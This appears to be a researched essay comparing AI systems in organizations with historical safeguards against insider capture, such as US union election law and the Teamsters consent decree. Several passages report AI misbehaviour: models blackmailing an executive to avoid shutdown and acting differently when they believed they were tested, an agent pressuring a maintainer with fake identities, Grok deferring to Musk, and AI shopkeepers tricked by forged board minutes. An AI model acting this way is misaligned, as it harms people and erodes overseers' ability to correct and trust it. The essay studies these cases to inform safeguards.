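Using AI to write an application might also help an applicant with an AI screener but hurt them with a recruiter. According to The Irish Times, nearly 90 percent of those surveyed admitted that they had probably rejected genuine applications because they thought an AI had written them. The experiments don't capture this possible conflict because a model makes the whole decision in them.

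These surveys count the employers that use AI screeners but don't track whom the screeners select. To find a slow change in an organization's staff, someone would have to compare the people rejected with the people hired over several years, and an employer who doesn't suspect a bias has little reason to pay for the comparison.

### Records: a model with access to the company's email

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study (2025) tested what models might do with private information in an organization's files. The researchers had 16 models from several developers handle email at a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, a model learned from the messages that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon, and found evidence that he was having an affair. In the main version of the test, the executive's plans conflicted with the goal the company had given the model.

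Many of the models threatened to reveal the executive's affair unless he canceled the shutdown. Anthropic ran the scenario 100 times for each model. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. OpenAI's o3 often misunderstood the scenario. In a version the researchers adapted for it, o3 blackmailed him in 9 percent of runs.

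These rates depended heavily on the set-up. The researchers put a threat, a secret and a deadline into a small number of emails and left the model few other ways to protect itself. When they removed both the planned shutdown and the conflict over goals, the blackmail stopped. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 percent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 percent of those in which it wrote that it was being tested.

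The last result may mean that the model would behave worse in a real office than in a test it recognized, or the runs in which it thought the scenario was real may have differed in some other way. A model's written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to what caused its behavior.

In the study, access to records was enough to give a system with no formal authority some power over its superior. But the models acted to stop one decision, not to take over the company, and blackmail is a poor way to capture an organization quietly because the victim knows about it at once. The executive could have confessed to his wife or called the technical staff. A model that changed what went into a weekly summary would give nobody such an obvious reason to complain, and the blackmail scenario doesn't test for this kind of manipulation.

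Newer models seem to do much better. Anthropic has since reported that its Claude models, beginning with Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, no longer resort to blackmail in this test. But the company was testing its own models, and the scenario has been public since June 2025. A newer model may have learned to recognize the scenario, or to avoid blackmail without becoming more trustworthy in general.

When Anthropic published the study, it said it knew of no such behavior in real use. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) includes that statement in its survey material, among passages based on the study. This is somewhat reassuring, but a company can know only about the cases that somebody notices and reports.

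### Records: governments that let AI read for them

Governments have begun to use AI to read documents that officials don't have time to read. The British government's Consult tool sorts the public's responses to proposed policies into themes. In its first live trial, reported in May 2025, it processed more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures. Officials checked its work and could compare its themes with their own reading of the responses. If officials stopped checking, ministers would learn the public's views mainly from the tool's summary.

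An AI tool used in administration can go wrong without anyone having an ulterior motive. DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, used AI to identify contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that the tool had marked more than 2,000. It treated about 1,100 contracts as worth $34 million each, when some were worth only $35,000. The programmer who wrote it said that other people needed to check its results. The tool could not cancel contracts itself, but an official in a hurry would begin with its list.

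### Procedure: changing whom an AI obeys

The order in which a model sees its options can affect its choice, as an agenda can affect a committee's. Żatuchin examined the runs in which Laurito and colleagues had recorded which text came first. In half of these runs, the order decided at least 40 percent of the items. On those items, the model chose whichever text came first, or whichever came second, even after the researchers swapped them. Models differed in which position they favored, and anyone who knew a particular model's preference could gain an advantage by setting the order. Users can easily guard against this by asking twice with the order reversed and ignoring answers that change.

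People have also used procedural rules to take control of an AI administrator. In Anthropic's Project Vend, which began in 2025, a version of Claude nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by message. Its customers, mostly Anthropic employees who enjoyed testing it, talked it into discounts and gifts that lost money.

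Anthropic later added an AI chief executive, called Seymour Cash, to supervise Claudius. Staff were supposed to help choose the new executive's name. But an employee made claims about votes that Claudius didn't verify, and persuaded it that a human colleague had been elected chief executive. Claudius couldn't count raised hands and had no membership list to check the result against.

The Wall Street Journal let the same kind of system run a vending machine in its newsroom in late 2025. Reporters persuaded Claudius, the AI agent running the machine, to give away its stock. Anthropic then installed a newer version with a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. One reporter produced a document stating that the business was a public-benefit corporation meant to bring fun to the staff, along with minutes of a board meeting that never took place. According to the minutes, the board had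 suspended the chief executive's powers and stopped all for-profit sales. After some discussion, both agents accepted this and made everything in the machine free again. The business ended the trial more than $1,000 in debt.

Both shops handled real money and goods, so they come closer to ordinary use than the invented email account does. But nearly everyone involved knew that the shopkeeper was an experiment, and many were trying to fool it. The trials therefore do not show how often such tricks would succeed against a system that guarded anything valuable.

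In both shops, people captured the AI administrator, not the other way round. Allen Wu needed the company's real seal to keep his position at Arm China, but the reporter needed only a plausible file. An organization that gives an AI agent the power to make payments or change records may also be giving that power to anyone who can forge a convincing resolution. The agent's supervisors can prevent this by having it accept new instructions only through a channel that other people can't use. In these trials, they could also switch off the AI shopkeeper.

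### Procedure: pressure and deference

An AI agent can also apply pressure itself. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a test in which an agent had used fake identities to press a software maintainer, who refused. The approach resembles that of the accounts that pressed the maintainer of XZ Utils to accept a successor. The incident shows that an agent may invent supporters for itself, but not that the method works or how often agents would try it.

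A model may also defer to someone who hasn't tricked it. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that a model consulted one individual's views. That model was probably Grok 4, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025, users noticed that when they asked Grok 4 for its opinion on subjects such as the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, it sometimes searched for Musk's statements before replying.

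xAI explained that the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, and had then looked for the views of the company or its owner so as to agree with them. The company said it had changed the model's instructions. If this explanation is right, nobody deliberately gave Grok a loyalty to Musk, so it doesn't count as a secret loyalty in the strict sense. The effect on users was similar, however, because they had asked a question and received an answer influenced by a man they hadn't mentioned.

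Users discovered the habit quickly because Grok displayed its searches. A model that had absorbed the same views during training would not have needed to search for them, and users could have judged it only by its answers. Grok was answering questions from the public, but if an organization used such a model to draft policy papers, the model's deference could influence the organization's decisions.

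### How far organizations have handed over decisions

The clearest figure on delegation is still Anthropic's estimate that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development under human supervision. Anthropic disclosed that it used its own models to rate how much Claude had led. The ratings may be accurate, but a company that wants to know how much it depends on a system would do better to have someone else measure that dependence.

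Albania has gone furthest in giving an AI system a public title. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an animated assistant on the government's website, as a minister. According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, he said it would manage and award all public contracts and make the process free of corruption. The government gave no details of how people would supervise the system or protect it from manipulation. A presidential decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, so formal authority remained with him.

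Rama defends Diella by arguing that a machine has no personal ties. In January 2026 he told The New York Times that technology has no friends, accepts no coffee and doesn't fear reprisals, according to Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026). He called Albania a country of cousins, where fair dealing is difficult. This is a reasonable argument against leaving contracts to officials with relatives in business. But the people who write the criteria, supply the documents and can change the software still have personal ties.

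Albania's National Agency for Information Society developed Diella using technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Pérez's *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (2026). ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that by Diella's first anniversary, the authorities were investigating the agency over an alleged scheme to rig public tenders. The allegation is unproven and concerns the agency, not Diella's decisions, but it puts the people with the best access to an anti-corruption system under suspicion of corruption.

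Anila Bisha, the actress whose face and voice Diella uses, sued the government for one million euros. She said she had agreed to lend her likeness to an online assistant, not to a minister. Ta Nea reported in March 2026 that a court in Tirana had refused to suspend Diella immediately but had let her case go ahead. Rama was still promoting Diella on September 25, when he told the United Nations General Assembly that Albania had created it to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026).

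None of these tests and deployments shows an AI system gaining lasting control of an organization. Diella has a minister's title, but Rama created the post and can abolish it. Claudius lost control of its shop. Grok's deference to Musk became public within days of the model's release. No one has shown that AI screeners have put a group of their choosing in charge of a company, but this is less reassuring than the lack of a known case for the other systems, because thousands of employers use screeners and few track whom they reject.

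## What has prevented or reversed capture

Unions in the United States have had to keep evidence about their elections since 1959. An employer that kept its rejected applications could similarly check, years later, whom its AI screener had turned away. Legislators, courts and members have tried many other ways to stop insiders from making themselves impossible to remove, and some have a long enough record to judge.

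### The 1959 law on American unions

Congress passed the Labor-Management Reporting and Disclosure Act after Senate hearings into corrupt unions. Several of its election rules limit what officers can do with records. According to the text the U.S. Department of Labor publishes, once in the month before the vote a candidate may inspect a list of the members whose jobs require them to belong to the union. If the union mails campaign literature for one candidate, it must do the same for the others on equal terms. Candidates can send observers to the count, and officials must keep the ballots for a year.

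The Act also covers trusteeship, in which a national union takes over a local one and appoints someone to run it. National leaders need this power to deal with corrupt local officers, but they can also use it against critics. The Act allows trusteeships for correcting corruption, carrying out labor contracts, restoring democratic procedures and pursuing the union's other "legitimate objects", a phrase that covers almost any purpose. The time limit is stricter. Courts presume that a properly adopted trusteeship is valid for 18 months, after which they must end it unless the union has clear and convincing proof that it is still needed.

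While a local union is under trusteeship, American law forbids counting the votes of its convention delegates unless its members chose them by secret ballot. This rule interrupts the circular flow of power. If a union president's trustee picked the delegates himself, as the Soviet party's committee in Samara did, the president couldn't lawfully use their votes to stay in office.

The case of the United Mine Workers shows what the Act could achieve and how long it could take. The union's presidents had run most of its districts through trustees for decades. In 1969 Joseph Yablonski ran against the president, Tony Boyle, and complained to the Labor Department about abuses during the campaign. The department declined to investigate until the voting was over. Boyle won by a wide margin, and three weeks later gunmen murdered Yablonski, his wife and his daughter. A jury later convicted Boyle of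 ordering the killings.

In May 1972 a federal judge threw out the United Mine Workers' 1969 election because the union's president, Tony Boyle, had used its money and newspaper for his campaign. The members voted again that December under government supervision and elected a reformer, Arnold Miller. The Labor Department had also sued over the union's trusteeships in 1964, and that case took until 1972.

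Boyle stayed in office during the legal challenge to his election because the Act presumes a disputed election valid until a court decides otherwise. Without this rule, anyone could unseat a union's officers by filing a weak complaint. But it also lets people who cheated keep using the office, as Frank Haxell's allies did in the British electricians' union until the 1961 judgment. Only the Labor Department can ask a court to overturn a completed election, so members also depend on the government to act.

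The Act didn't prevent the best-known case, and it's hard to say how many others it has prevented. It took effect across the country at once, so researchers can't compare unions covered by it with similar unions that weren't.

### The Teamsters under outside officers

Almost thirty years after the Act, organized crime still had a strong hold on the Teamsters, then the country's largest union, which represents truck drivers and many other workers. The Act lets a national union elect its officers at a convention if members choose the delegates by secret ballot. Most Teamsters delegates were local officials, who had little to gain by opposing the union's president.

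In 1988 federal prosecutors sued the union's leaders and alleged mobsters under a racketeering law. The union settled in March 1989 by accepting a consent decree, an agreement that a court enforces. The court appointed three officers: one to investigate members and bring charges, one to decide the cases and veto union spending where necessary, and one to supervise elections. From then on, members would elect the national leaders instead of the convention doing so. A review board later took over discipline, and Courthouse News notes that it could expel any member for conduct "unbecoming to the union".

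The leaders soon regretted the settlement and fought it. The judge issued hundreds of orders and opinions to make them comply, and he required anyone suing over the decree to do so in his court. Without that ruling, local officials could have delayed the work in courts across the country.

| Period | People facing charges, average per year |
|---|---|
| July 1989 to October 1992 | 75 |
| October 1992 to July 1997 | 43 |
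| July 1997 to July 2001 | 37 |
| 2001 to 2006 | 11 |
| 2006 to November 2010 | about 10 |

These averages add up to roughly 700 people. Some received only a suspension, and others resigned before a hearing. Heavy Duty Trucking reports that the union expelled hundreds of members with alleged ties to organized crime. The fall in charges may mean that there was less corruption, people hid it better, or the investigators had changed their priorities. They were still finding alleged members of crime families in 2010.

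Ron Carey, an outsider, won the first direct election, in 1991. He narrowly won again in 1996, but investigators then found that his campaign had diverted union money. The outside officers canceled the result, barred him from the new election and expelled him, although a jury later acquitted him of perjury. The officers had welcomed Carey's first victory, so his removal is good evidence that they weren't simply protecting the side they preferred.

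The contests remained unequal even when the votes were counted fairly. Jim Hoffa, Carey's successor, had the support of most of the union's roughly 7,000 officeholders and could give people jobs. In 2006 only a quarter of the local unions had a contested election for convention delegates. Supervising that year's elections cost $11.5 million.

Outside supervision of the Teamsters shrank in stages. By 2015, the government and the union agreed that the top leadership had long been free of organized crime, according to FreightWaves' *Fed monitoring of Teamsters, started in the 80's, is ending*. They replaced the decree with lighter oversight, and the union announced in February 2020 that the transition had ended (Teamsters, 2020). Two independent officers stayed on to investigate and judge corruption cases.

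In early September 2026 Judge Loretta Preska approved a request by the Teamsters and the Justice Department to end most of the remaining federal oversight of the union. Gruenberg (2026), in *After 37 years, federal oversight of Teamsters ends*, reports that the monitoring had cost members $4.5 million a year and had produced three minor cases in two years. That is $3 million a case, though a monitor who deters wrongdoing will also find few cases. According to Teamsters for Democratic Union's *Teamsters and Justice Department Move to Amend Monitoring of Union*, the investigator's post disappears, but the officer who reviews cases stays for at least three more years. The union also has to keep an outside director permanently.

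Teamsters members still have the right to elect their president directly, which Law360's *Election Reforms Key As Teamsters Monitorship Winds Down* describes as a key protection against organized crime. But a candidate needs the votes of 5 percent of convention delegates to get on the members' ballot. Hoffa's challenger in 2006 barely qualified, with 6 percent. In 2026, Gruenberg reports, only the president, Sean O'Brien, and his secretary-treasurer passed the threshold, with 91.5 percent each. Both won new terms without a vote of the members, which in effect gave the delegates back control of the agenda.

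Some members think the supervision is ending too soon. Crooks and Liars' *DOJ Trump Puppets Helping Teamsters Get Rid Of Govt Oversight* (2026), a post on a partisan blog that quotes The New York Times, says that more than 20 of them wrote to the court with concerns. It adds that the outside investigator had criticized the union's board for treating two officials leniently, and that he didn't get a new term when his contract ran out. This doesn't prove that he lost the job because of the criticism, but it matters who can decline to renew an outside monitor's contract.

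### Two parties in a printers' union

For decades, members of the International Typographical Union belonged to two rival parties, which competed for the national leadership and regularly replaced each other in office. *Union democracy* (Lipset, Trow and Coleman 1977, first published in 1956) draws on interviews with more than 400 members to explain why the parties lasted. AcaWiki's entry on the book calls it an extended rebuttal of Michels, who argued that organizations come to be ruled by a small group of leaders.

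The printers' union resisted capture partly because its officers didn't control what members knew. Printers often worked nights, so they spent their free time together and ran their own clubs and sports teams. News and complaints about the union traveled through these groups. The local unions were also older than the national one and had kept much of their independence, which gave the officers' opponents somewhere to build support.

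Appointments also mattered less than in most unions. Under the union's rules, available work went to printers by seniority, so leaders couldn't easily reward followers with jobs. Printers also earned good wages, so an officer who lost an election could return to the trade without becoming poor, unlike some of the German party students whom Michels described.

Lipset and colleagues studied one unusual union, and others would find it hard to copy. They could adopt its seniority rule, but it also relied on friendships among members, which no rule can create. The competition between parties that helped members control their leaders also depended on the craft, and it couldn't save their jobs when computers took over typesetting in the 1970s and 1980s. The union shrank quickly. Its members voted down a merger with the Teamsters in 1985 and agreed the next year to join the Communications Workers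 of America.

### Labour and Militant

Britain's Labour Party defended itself by expelling members of Militant, a Trotskyist group whose members had joined Labour to win it over from inside. The group had its own leadership, staff and policies, much like the "combat party" Selznick described, but its members claimed only to be supporters of a newspaper of the same name. Militant took over Labour's youth wing in the early 1970s, and by the mid-1980s it dominated the party in Liverpool, where Labour ran the city council.

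Reg Underhill, a Labour Party official, warned the party's national executive about Militant in 1975, but the executive took no serious action for years. Some of its members sympathized with the group, and others disliked the idea of a purge. After an inquiry in 1982, the executive expelled five members of the editorial board of Militant's newspaper, and the party's annual conference upheld the decision. The executive expelled several Liverpool leaders in 1986, including Derek Hatton, the council's deputy leader, and two members of parliament in 1991. By then, 16 years after Underhill's warning, Militant had lost most of its influence in the party.

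A dispute about procedure caused one delay. In March 1986 a judge ruled that executive members who had investigated the Liverpool cases shouldn't also vote on them. When the executive met without those members, seven others walked out in protest, leaving too few to make a decision. The party then set up a separate committee to hear disciplinary cases. This made expulsions easier, but it also meant that the people who brought a charge no longer decided it.

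Labour's leaders have used the same powers against open critics. In 1939 they expelled Stafford Cripps and Aneurin Bevan for campaigning for an alliance with other parties. Neither man belonged to a secret organization, and Bevan later founded the National Health Service as a Labour minister. In 2021 the executive banned four small left-wing groups, one of them a descendant of Militant, saying they were incompatible with the party's values. Critics said the leadership was getting rid of opponents.

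It can be hard to tell at the time whether a leader is expelling infiltrators or removing rivals, since a leader who wants to remove rivals will naturally describe them as infiltrators. Stalin used the Soviet party's ban on factions in this way. Labour's case against Militant was stronger than its case against Bevan because Labour had evidence that Militant was a concealed organization with its own discipline. The accused could also appeal to a conference and a court that the executive didn't control.

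### Appointment by merit

Leaders have fewer posts to give their followers when somebody else chooses officials by examination or qualifications. In *The Costs of Patronage* (2018), Guo Xu tested the effect of such a change on the governors of British colonies. The minister for the colonies had wide personal discretion over these appointments until a reform in 1930 took much of it away.

The study covers about 70 colonies from 1854 to 1966. Xu counted a governor as connected to the minister if they shared family ties, an aristocratic background or the same elite schooling. Ministers changed often, so the same governor could be connected one year and unconnected the next. Xu compared each governor's connected years with his unconnected years, to rule out the explanation that connected governors were a different kind of man.

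Before the reform, governors earned about 10 percent more when they were connected to the minister, because they got better-paid colonies. They also granted more tax exemptions, collected less revenue and invested less. These gaps disappeared after the reform. The study's design is unusually good, but it measures favoritism and performance in an empire whose Colonial Office was not being captured.

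*Patronage and Elections in U.S. States* (Folke, Hirano and Snyder, 2011) compares states that had introduced merit systems with states that had not yet done so. Parties in power were more likely to keep control where they could still hand out government jobs. This advantage was greater for parties that had governed for a long time.

Politicians can work around merit rules. The Pendleton Act of 1883 required examinations for some jobs in the larger American customs offices. In *Civil Service Exams and Organizational Performance*, Moreira and Pérez found that the new employees had better professional backgrounds and stayed longer, but the offices didn't collect revenue any more cheaply. Managers also had a reason to hire more people for posts exempt from the examinations. Job security can also make it hard for elected governments to replace officials who obstruct them.

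### Safeguards for AI systems

Most proposals for AI systems resemble these older safeguards, but few have faced a realistic test.

| Lever | Proposal | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments | A named person answers for each appointment and checks some of the rejections | Experiments have reduced one kind of screening bias |
| Records | Logs that the AI system can't change | Common in computer security, untested against capture |
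| Procedure | Published rules for government use | Proposal |
| Procedure | Several independent suppliers for critical systems | Proposal, with evidence that suppliers' models share some biases |
| All three | Audits for secret loyalties | Early research |

**Appointments.** A manager who is responsible for an AI system's shortlist of job applicants could read a random sample of the rejections. If one in 20 rejected applicants should have been accepted, a sample of 60 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. She would then need to compare more cases to find out whether the mistakes favored anyone. Letting less biased models vote too, as Xu, Li and Jiang did in their hiring experiments, is a tested remedy for a known bias, but it might not work against a preference nobody had thought to measure.

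**Records.** Forethought recommends that AI companies log how their staff use AI systems and review the logs for suspicious patterns. It also suggests taking a digital fingerprint of each model straight after training, which is a short code calculated from the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. If people store the code in several safe places, they can later check whether anyone has altered the model. The fingerprint can't reveal a loyalty that somebody put in during training, because it is taken afterwards and the code would still match.

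**Procedure.** Forethought proposes that governments publish rules forbidding partisan use of official AI systems, and that several bodies supervise how officials use them. No one person would be able to direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. Inside AI companies, separate human teams would control different stages of development, and even the most senior executives would need others' permission for the most dangerous kinds of access.

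Forethought accepts that a leader who wants power could abolish these rules, but argues that some would be hard for one leader to remove alone. A government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself, for example, and other powerful people would resist losing their share of control. Some leaders may also think of seizing power only when it looks easy. These arguments are plausible, but Stalin's rivals also had a share of control and still agreed to measures that weakened them. Forethought also warns that strict rules could slow useful work, which would give people a respectable reason to drop them.

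The open questions in Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* include how well existing defenses work, whether examining a model's internal workings can reveal a secret loyalty, and whether the loyalty can then be removed. One way to study detection is to build test models with a known loyalty and see whether auditors find it.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran a related test on a model with a hidden objective other than loyalty to a person. Forethought reports that auditors who could study the training data identified the objective, while a team that could only question the model did not. This supports giving auditors more access, but the researchers planted the objective themselves, and someone trying to deceive auditors might hide one more carefully.

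### When every office runs the same model

Rules about evidence should work for AI systems much as they do for unions. An organization can keep an AI system's inputs and recommendations where the system can't reach them, as American unions keep their ballots. It can also borrow the 18-month limit on trusteeships. For example, a hospital that lets an AI system schedule its staff could make that permission expire after 18 months unless somebody shows that the hospital still needs the system. The review would be worth little if the system wrote the case for its own renewal.

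Outside enforcement also applies to capture by a model. Volunteers and officials from beyond Croatian Wikipedia removed its administrators after local complaints had failed for years. An outside body could order an organization to stop using a model. Unlike Tony Boyle, who could stay in office during an appeal, the model couldn't remain in use unless someone let it. But the organization would need another system, or staff who still knew how to do the work.

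Safeguards that rely on one office to check another are much less secure when the offices use the same AI model. To get a false payment out of a city, a thief usually has to deceive or recruit people in the departments that request, approve and audit it. A hidden loyalty in a model that all three use could be enough. Buying from different companies may not solve this. Forethought points out that separate developers still share a single point of failure if they all build their products with AI from one project. The city would have to ask each supplier which model its product uses and which models helped build it.

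Appeals have the same weakness if a copy of the model that rejected an applicant is also used to review her appeal. The judge in the Militant case similarly didn't want investigators to vote on their own cases. A model from another developer would be better, but it could share some of the first model's biases, so a person should hear at least some appeals.

A test of one copy of a model applies to every office that runs the same model with similar instructions, whereas a test of one human official reveals little about the next. Thorough testing therefore takes little effort, but a model that can detect the test could pass it everywhere at once. Rival factions would gain less from competing if both relied on the same assistant for news about the organization. The printers, by contrast, could compare what their officers told them with what they heard from one another after work.
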